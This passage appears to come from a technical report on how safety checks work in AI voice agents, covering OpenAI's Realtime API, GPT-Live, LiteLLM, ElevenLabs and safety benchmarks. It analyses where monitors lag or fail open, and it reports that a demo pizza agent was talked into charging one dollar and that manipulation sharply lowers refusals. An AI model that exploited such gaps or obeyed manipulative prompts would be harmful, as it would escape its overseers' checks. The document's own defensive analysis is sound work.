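Whether the caller stops hearing a blocked reply also depends on how the app connects to OpenAI. With WebRTC, the usual method for browsers, the server discards its remaining audio when the reply stops. With a WebSocket, the method OpenAI describes for servers, the app has to stop playback itself. Audio arrives faster than the app plays it, so several seconds may already be waiting in the app. If the developer forgets this step, the caller keeps hearing the forbidden reply after the guardrail has stopped the model.

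Controlling playback also helps, because the app can delay the start of each reply. With the assumptions above and the default interval, a single delay of 2.17 seconds would keep the caller from hearing any unchecked text, since every later verdict would arrive before the speech it covers. A first check at 20 characters would cut the delay to 0.83 seconds. Neither delay is short for a conversation, but both are far shorter than the 10.5 seconds it would take to check a complete 600-character reply before playing it.

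The library also has a Python version, whose voice agents are still in beta. Their guardrails work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide* notes that voice agents support only output guardrails, so the library has no ready-made check on what the caller says. When a guardrail fires, the library sends the app an event instead of raising an error, so the app's normal error handling won't catch it.

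In both versions the check covers only the words of the reply and misses its tone.

### Holding the answer until the check has finished

A developer can also make the model wait by using an API setting that keeps the turn detector running but stops the server from replying automatically. The app then receives the caller's transcript, checks it and tells the server to reply. OpenAI recommends this for moderation if the developer accepts "a bit more latency."

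LiteLLM offers a ready-made version in its proxy, a program that sits between the app and OpenAI's servers. As *Realtime API Guardrails* explains, the proxy switches off automatic replies as soon as a session starts. It passes the caller's audio on unchanged, waits for the transcript and runs a filter on it. If the text passes, the proxy requests a reply. If not, it has the model speak a warning, and the developer can also set the proxy to end the session.

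The caller hears none of the answer to a blocked request, rather than the 33 characters in the example above, but every caller waits longer on every turn. LiteLLM publishes no figures, but the extra delay is roughly the time the recogniser needs after the caller stops speaking, plus the time for the check and one more message to the server. If the recogniser and the check take 0.5 seconds each, every reply starts at least a second later, which adds at least 20 seconds of silence to a 20-turn call. Agora measured about 1.3 seconds for a reply from ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, so an extra second would nearly double the wait. Checking against a simple word list takes almost no time, so the added delay would then be mainly the recogniser's half second.

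The developer can trade some accuracy for a shorter delay. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcriber has five settings for how long it waits before producing text, and longer waits can improve the transcript. In the default arrangement, a slow transcript delays only the filter, but here it delays the conversation.

Waiting for the transcript solves the timing problem but doesn't make the transcript accurate. If the recogniser mishears the request, the caller waits an extra second and the model still answers something that nobody checked. The proxy also doesn't check the reply, so a harmful answer to an innocent question gets through. To check both the request and the reply, a developer has to combine the hold with output guardrails.

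LiteLLM claims that the model never processes a blocked instruction, but this is doubtful for the Realtime API because the server adds the caller's audio to the conversation before the transcript exists. The claim would be true in a cascade, where the language model receives nothing until the filter has approved the text. In the Realtime API, the model speaks the warning within the same conversation, and LiteLLM's description doesn't include a step that deletes the audio, so the blocked request may still influence later replies. The API lets a developer delete a message from the conversation, which would probably prevent this.

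According to LiteLLM's documentation, only the company's own content filter currently supports this mode. If a developer configures another supplier's filter for it, the proxy logs an error but starts anyway, and calls run without protection. A developer who doesn't read the log could believe the filter is working. The sample configuration uses a short list of blocked phrases and the old model gpt-4o-realtime-preview, and LiteLLM reports no tests of how much the filter catches.

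The hold works only because the Realtime API has turns. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers to remove response triggers when they switch to GPT-Live, because the full-duplex model controls when it speaks.

### What OpenAI checks and what the developer must build

OpenAI runs its own checks on the API. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) mentions "active classifiers" that can halt a session if they detect a violation of OpenAI's rules on harmful content. The announcement doesn't specify whether these classifiers work on sound or on transcripts, how quickly they act or how often they are wrong. Developers therefore can't tell from it how much of a harmful reply a caller might hear before OpenAI ends the session.

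| Check | Who sets it up | What it checks | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session classifiers | OpenAI | Not published | During the session, by halting it |
| Output guardrail | Developer | Transcript of the reply | While the reply plays |
| Hold on the answer | Developer, or a proxy such as LiteLLM | Transcript of the caller's turn | Before the reply starts |
| Tool approval | Developer | The action the model requests | Before the action |

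OpenAI's classifiers enforce OpenAI's rules, but most companies also have their own. An American property company, for example, must not let its voice agent steer buyers towards or away from a neighbourhood because of their race. An agent could do that politely, and a classifier for harmful content would probably miss it. Zillow, a property company that tested GPT-Realtime-2, says in OpenAI's announcement that the model complies with fair housing rules more reliably. That is a customer's claim in a product launch, and it is about the model's own behaviour. Zillow would have to build any check on that rule outside the model itself.

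A developer could have the Realtime model itself check some rules. The second request that produces a better transcript can also ask for a verdict, and OpenAI lists validation among its possible uses. The model would judge the audio directly, so a recogniser's mistakes would not affect the check, which could in principle take tone into account. Like the better transcripts, this check would probably cost much more than a text filter. The model may also repeat the mistake it should catch, and OpenAI publishes no results for this use.

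Developers have the firmest control over actions. When a voice agent wants to look up a record or pay a refund, the model sends the app a function name and arguments as text, and the app carries out the request. The Agents SDK can pause at this point until a person or a program approves. In OpenAI's example, a refund request goes to a server, where a different model evaluates it with the conversation history before the app acts. The agent can't process new requests while it waits, so OpenAI suggests having it announce the step first. The check can take several seconds and still prevent the refund completely. But it relies on the conversation history, and the caller's side of that history comes from the same recogniser. For an important refund, the agent should therefore repeat the amount and the account back to the caller before the app pays.

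## GPT-Live: checking a conversation that has no turns

Developers using the Realtime API can hold the model's answer until a filter has checked the caller's request, if they accept some delay. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, has no natural point at which to do this. According to OpenAI, the model decides many times per second whether to talk, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

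Suppose a user asks how many tablets to take at once. While the model is reading out the dose on the label, the user talks over it to ask, "And what if I took the whole box?" A filter would have been right to pass the first question as harmless, but the second changes what the first one meant after the model has already started answering.

### Speech on one path, everything else on another

Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live's audio travels between the user's device and the voice model on a dedicated fast path. Delegation and tool use run on a separate asynchronous path, so a slow tool can delay its own result but can't stall the speech.

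In InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live's Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction*, Uberti states the rule more strictly. The live path only handles audio and computes the next piece of speech, and "everything else" happens on the other side. He adds that the team had to rethink how it feeds voice data to OpenAI's safety systems.

If that rule has no exceptions, the safety checks are on the slower side too. They could then stop a sentence partway through but couldn't approve it before it was spoken. OpenAI doesn't state this outright, but it fits the description in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* of checks that run alongside the conversation.

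Some of those checks also need turns, so they work on messages that the server assembles from the continuous audio. Uberti and Malkani explain that if the assistant murmurs "mm hmm" while the user talks, the server shouldn't necessarily make it a separate message, though a real interjection often becomes one. A check that works on messages therefore receives a conversation that other software has already edited.

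### Five ways to intervene

OpenAI's system card lists five measures the system can take when it detects potentially unsafe content, but it doesn't specify what triggers each one. The second and third columns below are inferred from what each measure does.

| Intervention | What the system has to know | When it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the reply | Where the answer is heading | Before the harmful part begins |
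| Interrupt the reply | That the current speech is unsafe | Within a few words |
| Play a spoken safety message | What kind of danger is involved | While the user is still listening |
| Show support resources as text | What kind of help the user may need | During the call, or soon after |
| End the call | That the danger outweighs the loss of the conversation | Before the next harmful exchange |

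Support resources can be shown with the most delay, but a user whose phone is in a pocket won't see them. Steering needs the earliest warning because the system has to predict how the model will finish a sentence. Ending the call requires the most certainty because a false alarm could cut off someone in a crisis who was getting reasonable help.

For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support flows, including crisis helplines, to voice. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may be notified if there are signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. This notification can still be useful minutes later, so the check that triggers it can be slower and more careful than one that interrupts the conversation.

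OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the live checks work on sound or on transcripts, how fast they act, or how often they miss something or raise a false alarm. The card describes the safeguards as "on par with the existing safety stack for text models," with some additions for voice. Together with the need for turns built from partial transcripts, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the checking works on text. It also leaves open what the additions for voice do.

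Without these facts, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate even roughly how much of a harmful sentence a user hears, though they can for the Realtime API's output guardrails.

OpenAI had a good opportunity to measure the error rate before launch, when it ran GPT-Live on a growing share of real voice sessions and discarded the output while users continued to hear Advanced Voice Mode. Uberti and Malkani report lessons from this test about latency, capacity and dropped connections, but they don't say whether OpenAI also counted false alarms.

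### What the safety scores measure

The card's numbers measure the safety of the models' own responses. OpenAI gave the models difficult prompts and graded the answers. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* misreads the numbers as the share of disallowed content that GPT-Live "flagged," which would make them a measure of detection.

OpenAI built two sets of prompts. The production set comes from recordings of users who had agreed to share their conversations, and OpenAI took steps to remove personal information from it. For the synthetic set, OpenAI used its safety policies to generate written prompts for difficult and rare cases, then converted them into speech. Only the synthetic set has scores for hate and gore.

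GPT-Live-1, the model for paying users, compares as follows with the version of Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) that it replaced:

| Paid model | Production: AVM | Production: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: AVM | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
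| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Free users get GPT-Live-1 mini, which replaced AVM mini:

| Free model | Production: AVM mini | Production: GPT-Live-1 mini | Synthetic: AVM mini | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
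| Mental health | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The paid model's largest gain on real recordings is in the illicit behaviour category, from 0.74 to 0.97. Some of this gain may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI built each category of the production set around cases where the AVM models were not yet giving ideal responses, so the set covers the old models' weaknesses but leaves out any that only the new model has. GPT-Live could therefore score higher without being safer overall.

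It's hard to say how large this bias is. If the set contained only clear failures, AVM should have scored close to zero, yet it scored 0.96 on sexual content. OpenAI may have included near misses and similar cases. It also tested the latest versions of the old models, which it may have fixed since the failures occurred. OpenAI points out that neither set reflects how often problems occur in normal use, so a score of 0.97 doesn't mean 3% of ChatGPT's voice replies are unsafe.

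Emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant for emotional support, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on production prompts. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and says it isn't statistically significant. It doesn't publish the number of prompts, but the claim gives a rough upper limit. Assume that each score is the share of prompts with a safe reply, and that OpenAI compared two independent shares at the usual 5% level. The drop then fails to reach significance only if

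1.96 × √((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / n) > 0.06

which gives fewer than about 270 prompts per model. By the same test, the gain in illicit behaviour would be significant with a few dozen. A set that small is good enough to confirm big improvements but can easily miss a moderate decline. The share of failures rose by half, from 12% to 18%, and the test can't tell whether that was chance.

There is some reason to take the drop seriously. GPT-Live's score in the same category rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts, but it seems to have got worse on real conversations. OpenAI says that real conversations often have longer histories, more ambiguous context and persistent attempts to steer the model, and that failures in them can be subtler. Reliance probably develops in such conversations, over many friendly exchanges that each look harmless. OpenAI also designed GPT-Live to be more pleasant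 to talk to, which could make the problem worse even if every reply follows the rules. The company's response is longer-term measurement and monitoring after launch, which makes sense because no single sentence reveals this kind of harm.

GPT-Live-1 mini, the free model, needs closer monitoring than the paid model because it scored lower on both emotional reliance (0.78) and mental health (0.84) with production prompts.

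For the production set, OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated it. Because transcription comes first, it is unclear whether GPT-Live received the recordings or only their transcripts. If it received only transcripts, the test left out the tone, noise and accents that make real recordings valuable. For the synthetic set, OpenAI states that it used speech as input. It doesn't say for either set whether the grader considered how the reply sounded.

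OpenAI ran the tests with delegation, as in ChatGPT at launch, when GPT-5.5 did the work in the background. The scores may not apply to GPT-Live-1.1, which paying subscribers got in October, or to a developer's app that delegates to a different model.

### Red teaming without the guardrails

Internal and external testers also looked for failures by hand, in several languages. They started with a version that had no safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. Their tests included self-harm, emotional reliance, scams, impersonation, identifying speakers or their sensitive traits, and distorted audio. Sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work, and OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust.

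OpenAI also lists "child-coded voice" among the topics. This could mean testers who sounded like children or attempts to make the model sound like one; OpenAI doesn't specify which. A transcript isn't enough to check either, so a published result would have been useful, but the card doesn't include results by topic or the number of testers.

The testers worked without any system-level safeguards. This is a sensible way to examine the training, because safeguards could hide its failures, but it means the red teaming provides no evidence about the live checks. The card lists interventions, but there is no published evidence of how well they work.

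### What developers can stop, and what they can't

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). Its guides describe the guardrails in far more detail than the system card does, because developers have to build the guardrails themselves.

OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends a second connection, called a sideband, between the developer's server and the running conversation. The server receives transcripts of both sides in fragments through this connection, and a small, fast model can check them as they arrive. If the check finds a problem, the server blocks any action the request would have caused and sends the voice model a corrective instruction, such as to stop speaking and refuse briefly. Actions that need approval should stay blocked if the check fails or times out.

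The instruction can interrupt the model mid-sentence, but the model may not obey it. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns that instructions don't precisely control when GPT-Live stops speaking. The server gets an acknowledgement at about the time the instruction reaches the model, but this doesn't prove that the model has obeyed or that the caller's speaker is silent. The mute command mutes the caller's microphone and leaves the assistant talking.

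To silence the assistant reliably, the app has to control playback itself, by muting or dropping the incoming audio and discarding any audio waiting to play. As OpenAI notes, the sideband can't do this alone, and no instruction can take back words the caller has already heard.

A stricter app can check the assistant's speech before playing it. It holds the audio until the matching transcript arrives, then plays it only if the check passes. But GPT-Live doesn't mark where a spoken reply ends. OpenAI advertises built-in turn detection for the API, while its *Managing GPT-Live sessions* describes transcript fragments with no event marking a completed turn. The developer therefore has to split the speech into segments with a separate detector, and a pause may only mean the model is still composing its answer.

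Holding back each segment of speech until it has been checked adds considerable delay. A model that reacts to the user several times per second probably can't generate speech far ahead of playback, so we can assume that it produces speech at speaking pace. If a segment lasts three seconds and the check takes half a second, the caller hears the segment 3.5 seconds after the model began it. Adding the median delay of 1.1 seconds that Agora measured for GPT-Live in ChatGPT gives 4.6 seconds, close to the five seconds of the old cascade. Delay also affects short sounds, because an "mhmm" that arrives a second late may land in the middle of the caller's next sentence.

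Blocked speech also stays in the model's context, so the model continues as if the caller had heard it, even though the caller heard silence or a substitute. OpenAI advises developers to test how the conversation proceeds after a block.

Long calls may also lose earlier corrections. When a conversation fills more than 90% of the model's context window, a fresh copy of the model takes over. According to OpenAI, it receives the original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of recent messages and summary. OpenAI doesn't promise that a correction from the middle of the call will be carried over, so a careful developer would resend important ones.

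Some rules require the assistant to say something specific, such as that the call may be recorded. A developer can instruct GPT-Live to say a sentence word for word, but OpenAI recommends playing a prepared recording when the exact wording matters. The recording is probably the most reliable guardrail in OpenAI's guides, since no model is involved.

### Delegation as a checkpoint

When a user wants something done, GPT-Live usually has to pass the task to another model, which works in text. OpenAI relies on this division in its risk assessment. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the "High" level for biological, chemical or cyber risks without delegating. When GPT-Live does delegate, the background model's safeguards apply to the work that model does.

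A refund by phone shows where a developer can check:

1. The caller asks for the shipping fee back.
2. GPT-Live signals that it is delegating. If the developer runs the background model, the signal contains an identifier and a time but not the request itself.
3. The background model receives the conversation so far and works out what the caller wants.
4. It asks the app to run a function, for example a refund of 5 euros on order A0042.
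5. The app checks permissions and confirmations, then runs the function or refuses.
6. The result goes back to GPT-Live, which tells the caller.

At step 3 a filter can check text, but that text isn't a neatly written question. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, sends the background model the transcript since the previous delegation, and the model has to find the request in it. The transcript can contain errors, unfinished phrases and corrections.

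Step 5 is the strongest checkpoint in the system, for the same reasons as tool approval in the Realtime API. However, the app's approval doesn't cover every tool. If OpenAI runs the background model, it also runs certain tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution, and returns their results without asking the developer's app to run anything.

Step 6 depends on who runs the background model. A developer who runs it can review its answer and remove parts before GPT-Live receives it. If OpenAI runs it, the answer can go straight to GPT-Live. Developer review still has a weak point, because OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase the results it reads out. A filter might approve "one tablet every six hours, no more than four a day," and the caller might hear a shorter version without the daily limit.

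If the caller interrupts, or a guardrail silences the assistant, the background model keeps working on the task. The app has to cancel the refund separately and check whether it has already gone through.

Much of a conversation never reaches the text checkpoint because GPT-Live decides what to delegate. Developers can influence this decision through the prompt, and OpenAI suggests that the voice model handle greetings, brief clarifications and anything it can answer from the conversation itself. This will often include comfort and small talk, so emotional reliance, the category with the falling score, is likely to develop mostly where the checkpoint doesn't apply. The model can also say "I'm checking that" without delegating anything.

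Sound doesn't pass to the background model automatically, so the model can't detect whether the caller was crying. For decisions that depend on sound, OpenAI tells developers to send the audio to a separate detector. In its example, a second voice model checks part of the call for whether a person or an answering machine has picked up. The app holds back the assistant's speech until there is enough evidence. A developer could try the same arrangement for signs of distress or a child's voice, but OpenAI offers no tested detector for either.

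The checkpoint matters more as GPT-Live gains access to more tools. In July, OpenAI described the cyber risk of the voice models themselves as highly constrained, because they couldn't execute code and lacked broad access to tools. By 3 August, ChatGPT Voice could control a user's computer and coordinate agents in the desktop app, according to Uberti and Malkani. Developers can also connect a model from another company. OpenAI says delegated work reflects the safety training of the model behind it, so in that case the protection depends on the other company's model.

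### An open microphone and a spoken "yes"

A full-duplex model receives everything the microphone picks up, including a television or a colleague at the next desk. Agora's test showed that GPT-Live sometimes answers these voices. OpenAI lists reactions to background speech and to speech meant for another person among its evaluations for the API.

Developers can reduce the problem with instructions. OpenAI suggests telling the model not to treat a cough, music or nearby conversation as a new request, or to respond only when someone addresses it directly. The model may follow such an instruction most of the time, which is good enough for avoiding unwanted interruptions but not for protecting a bank account.

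The transcripts don't help with this either. GPT-Live labels text as coming from the user's side or the assistant's and adds approximate times. If a colleague says "yes" near the phone and the recogniser picks it up, the word appears in the same stream as the account holder's words.

Even the right person's "yes" can be ambiguous. OpenAI points out that it may confirm an appointment, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. Full-duplex conversation adds another difficulty because people say "mm-hmm" while they listen. One of OpenAI's sample prompts tells the model to treat this as a signal to keep talking. But if the assistant is saying "I can transfer the full amount today," the same "mm-hmm" could be mistaken for consent.

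OpenAI advises letting the background model interpret the answer in context and having the app keep its own record of what the user confirmed. If the caller changes Thursday to Friday, the app deletes the confirmation for Thursday and gives the request a new version number. Before booking, it checks that the date, the slot and the confirmation still match. This prevents the app from acting on an outdated "yes," but it doesn't establish who said it.

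For most consequential actions, asking for a tap or a code is simpler and better than recognising the account holder's voice, which creates a biometric check with its own errors and legal duties. The assistant can read out the amount and the recipient, and the app can then ask the user to tap on a device where they have signed in or to enter a code. A bystander can say "yes" but usually can't do either of these.

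The open microphone also affects people who never wanted to talk to the assistant. With a sideband, the developer's server can receive copies of the raw audio and run a check on the sound. OpenAI notes that these copies contain the input from before muting. If an app uses only OpenAI's mute command and keeps sending audio, the model stops receiving the caller's speech, but the monitoring server still receives it. An app that shows a crossed-out microphone should therefore stop recording on the device.

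### Acting before the sentence ends

Since 15 October 2026, developers have been able to connect GPT-Live to OpenAI's Decisions API, a service that answers predefined questions about text and images with short, structured results. OpenAI says an app can "act while your user is speaking" or react to what GPT-Live says. GPT-Live can call the service itself, or the app can call it whenever new transcript text arrives from the user or GPT-Live.

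OpenAI describes Decisions as ten times faster than its standard interface for text models. Since 22 October, one request can contain up to 400 questions. A developer could use this as a guardrail by asking, for each fragment, whether the caller has mentioned self-harm, whether the assistant has promised a refund and whether someone has read out a card number. The changelog lists text and images as inputs, so such a check would still analyse the words but not the voice. There are also no published error rates for Decisions on unfinished speech.

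The same feature can start an action too early. A caller might say, "Cancel my hotel booking," pause, and add, "if they won't change the date." An app that acted during the pause would have cancelled a room the caller wanted to keep. OpenAI warns that later speech can change a request, and tells developers to discard outdated results and keep their usual permission checks for consequential actions.

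How early an app acts should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If it looks up free rooms after half a sentence, it wastes a search at worst. Pausing the assistant because of a suspicious fragment delays the conversation by a second or two, so some false alarms from a guardrail are acceptable. A cancellation or a payment may be impossible to undo, so the app should wait until the caller has finished and confirmed.

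### Watermarks and voices made to order

On 31 July, OpenAI added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported audio from GPT-Live. Anyone can use OpenAI's public verification tool to check whether a supported audio file carries one of the company's provenance signals. OpenAI says organisations can also build this check into their own software.

A watermark can help identify generated audio afterwards, but it doesn't block anything during the conversation. For example, it could help a newsroom establish that a supposed recording of a politician came from OpenAI's system. A file without the mark could still come from another company's model. OpenAI gives no detection rate in its announcement and doesn't say whether the mark survives a phone line or being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

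These limits became more important in the autumn. ChatGPT had launched GPT-Live with nine fixed voices, but on 16 October OpenAI let all API customers create a custom voice from a written description. How well the API avoids harmful combinations of voice and content now depends partly on which descriptions OpenAI accepts. On 2 November OpenAI opened outgoing phone calls to all organisations. A person who answers such a call hears only a voice and has no file to submit unless they record the call. During the call, they depend on the caller to disclose that the voice is artificial.

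## Eleven Realtime and other systems that keep text in the middle

Developers who don't want to build checks around a conversation without turns can keep using a cascade, though it may be labeled "speech-to-speech." ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, launched Eleven Realtime on 20 October 2026 in two versions, the cheap Mini and the more capable Max. Both are cascades, but *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) explains that the company calls them speech-to-speech models because customers send audio and get audio back.

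Kim says this design lets developers check the text to find out whether the agent misheard the caller or made a bad decision, and lets ElevenLabs use the same text to apply guardrails and remove personal data. Kim also reports that Max starts speaking after 0.57 seconds on average and Mini after 0.62, in tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. If customers get similar results, the usual objection that cascades are slow is no longer much of a reason to choose a native model. But Kim doesn't say whether any guardrails were running during the tests, and none of the benchmarks in the announcement measures safety.

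Whether a customer gets the guardrails also depends on how they connect. The guardrails are part of ElevenAgents, the company's platform for building agents. ElevenLabs also offers the models through an interface that copies OpenAI's Realtime API, so developers can switch by changing an address and a model name in their code. Kim notes that this interface runs separately from ElevenAgents. Developers who switch this way get a system with text in the middle, but probably not the guardrails that ElevenLabs gives as a reason for keeping text there.

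### One team's reasons for turning down GPT-Live

*Agent in the middle* is a development team's account of building a voice mode for its assistant. OpenAI released GPT-Live during the work, and the team considered using it. They decided against it because they would have had to rebuild the assistant's tools, memory and approval steps inside OpenAI's system, and they saw no way to pass hard questions to a stronger model. Content filtering wasn't one of their reasons.

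The second reason doesn't fit the current product, because GPT-Live delegates hard tasks to a background model that developers can supply themselves. This also weakens the first reason, since that model can probably use existing tools and approval steps.

The account is more useful as a description of how a cascade becomes fast. The team doesn't describe any content filters, but several of its techniques would make life harder for one:

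- The system starts working on a reply as soon as the user falls silent, and undoes the turn if the user was only pausing. An input filter that ran at that moment might check half a request.
- The synthesiser gets the opening clause of a reply as soon as it exists, so an output filter would have only a clause to judge.
- During long tasks, a small model tells the user aloud what is happening. These remarks never enter the transcript, so someone who reviews the log won't know that the user heard them.
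- If a component that reduces delay doesn't respond in time, the conversation continues without it. This is sensible for turn-taking, but a safety filter built the same way would let everything through whenever it was overloaded.

### From the caller's words to the agent's reply

WebRTC.ventures, a consultancy that builds voice agents, has published a reference design with filters at three points. It uses Whisper as the recogniser, an OpenAI language model, a synthesiser called Kokoro and GLiGuard, a small classifier for personal data and other risks. Suppose a caller reads out a card number and asks for a refund on Tuesday's order:

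1. A voice activity detector signals that the caller has finished, and Whisper produces the transcript.
2. The first filter checks the transcript. It can pass the text, remove the card number or block the whole turn. If it blocks the turn, the language model receives a note telling it to ask again without sensitive data.
3. The language model requests the refund, and the app's own rules determine whether to allow it.
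4. The language model writes its answer. A second filter can block or replace it, or hand the call to a person.
5. Kokoro turns the approved text into speech.

The cascade has an advantage at step 2 because, if the filter works, the language model never receives the card number. In OpenAI's Realtime API, by contrast, the caller's audio is already part of the conversation by the time a transcript exists. The cascade has no advantage at step 3, since developers can control tool calls just as well with a native model.

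WebRTC.ventures shows code only for the input filter. This simplified sample treats a missing or unrecognised classifier result as safe, so a fault could let sensitive text through unless another part of the system caught it.

A demonstration Red Hat published in June 2026 better illustrates the practical difficulties. Visitors order from a pizza shop's voice agent, and they could talk an early version into charging one dollar. The developer first switched on every available detector, but these needed the complete text, and the agent had been built to pass text along in pieces. One detector wrongly flagged the shop's own security instructions as an attack, and another classed the menu as mild gibberish because it was a list of food names.

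The final version checks only the latest message from the caller, and it screens the ordering agents' replies without the gibberish detector. These changes reduce false alarms, but a filter that checks one message at a time can miss a harmful request spread over several. The developer also found a newer manipulation detector that classified all six sample messages correctly. The older one had missed the one-dollar trick and given an ordinary pizza order a suspicion score of 0.77. Six messages are enough to reject the older detector, but too few to show that the newer one is good.

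Cloudflare's *Voice*, the documentation for a toolkit in beta, describes three points where developers can run their own code and drop an utterance: after transcription, before synthesis and after synthesis. The code that runs after synthesis receives the finished audio, so it could check how a sentence sounds before the caller hears it. The documentation lists no equivalent check for the caller's audio. The toolkit synthesises replies sentence by sentence, so a filter may find a problem in the third sentence after the caller has heard the first two.

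### How long the filters take

The published delays come from vendors, which don't explain how they measured them. Retell AI, which sells phone agents, says its guardrails add about 50 milliseconds to a call. When a guardrail detects a prohibited topic, the caller hears a placeholder message and the call continues. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* gives about 500 milliseconds per request for Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model used as a safety classifier. According to ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, a reply that waits for approval from the company's own filters starts 200 to 500 milliseconds later.

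| Filter | What it can stop | What it misses | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the language model | Personal data, abuse, manipulation | Anything the recogniser got wrong | About 50 ms (Retell AI) to 500 ms (Cloudflare) |
| Before a tool call | An action that breaks the app's rules | Harmful speech | None published; very little for a fixed rule |
| Before synthesis | Forbidden wording | Harmful tone | 200–500 ms if the reply waits (ElevenLabs) |

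If an agent with Max's response time waited half a second for a check on the request and another half second for a check on the reply, it would start speaking after almost 1.6 seconds instead of 0.57.

ElevenLabs also lets developers run the output filter while the reply plays. Often less than 500 milliseconds of audio gets out before the system ends the call. At 15 characters per second, that is seven or eight characters, compared with 33 in the earlier example for OpenAI's Agents SDK. ElevenLabs doesn't explain the difference, but text probably has a head start in a cascade, because the language model writes much faster than anyone speaks and the synthesiser can't begin until it has some text. The formula from that example then becomes

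characters heard = s × (N / g + c − d)

where N is now the number of characters the filter needs, d is the time between the first text and the first sound, and s, g and c mean the same as before. Assume that the language model writes 300 characters per second, the filter needs 100 of them, the check takes 0.3 seconds and the synthesiser takes 0.2 seconds to start. The caller then hears 15 × (0.33 + 0.3 − 0.2), or about six characters. If the synthesiser took 0.7 seconds to start, the caller would hear none.

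The company advertises that in the waiting mode "nothing reaches the user unchecked," but its documentation recommends the other mode for voice because waiting can make voice agents behave less predictably. If a customer follows this advice, callers may hear the start of a forbidden reply, even though the design would allow a complete check. The documentation predates Eleven Realtime and describes the guardrails as an alpha version, so the figures and the advice may have changed.

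Redacting personal data also protects less than Kim's announcement might suggest. ElevenLabs offers to redact the conversation history after a call ends, which protects the stored record, but by then the language model has already received the data. In the WebRTC.ventures design, a filter removes the data before it reaches the model.

### The same requests as text and as speech

People who argue for a text stage often assume that models are less safe when a request arrives as audio. VoiceBench, an early test from 2024, measured how well voice assistants handled written instructions converted to speech with noise and varied speakers. Newer experiments apply the same idea to safety.

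Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave native models the same harmful requests in writing, in clean speech and in speech with varied voices and some background noise. Most of the speech was synthetic. The requests covered 20 kinds of harm, and a reply counted as a refusal if the model declined or offered only safe help. The English results were:

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
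|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

Speech hardly changed the refusal rate for the open models, and both Gemini models refused spoken requests more often than written ones. The results were a little less stable in Chinese, where Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate fell from 89.1% for text to 84.7% for varied speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found only small differences, with Phi-4 tending to give more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text. Models are therefore generally no less likely to refuse a plainly harmful request when it is spoken. Deliberate manipulation lowered refusal rates steeply in both formats.

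Passwords, card numbers and similar secrets were an exception. When asked to repeat, format or save them, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 24% of written cases and 81% of cases with varied speech. The open models disclosed them in roughly 60 to 80% of cases, whether written or spoken. Reading a number back to its owner can be useful, so not every case would cause harm. A text filter is well suited to catching these secrets because many have a fixed format, and Red Hat's agent already uses simple patterns to find card numbers.

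*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) compared native models directly with cascades. It used synthetic speech to request harmful actions with software tools, with 256 requests in English and 480 in six Indian languages. All cascades used Whisper. Every model had instructions to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

| System | Design | Refused, English | Refused, Indian languages |
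|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Native | 19.7% | 4.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Native | 7.5% | 15.3% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | Native | 51.8% | 2.7% |
| Whisper + Qwen3 8B | Cascade | 56.0% | 46.5% |
| Whisper + Gemma 3 27B | Cascade | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Whisper + Llama 3.3 70B | Cascade | 39.0% | 47.1% |

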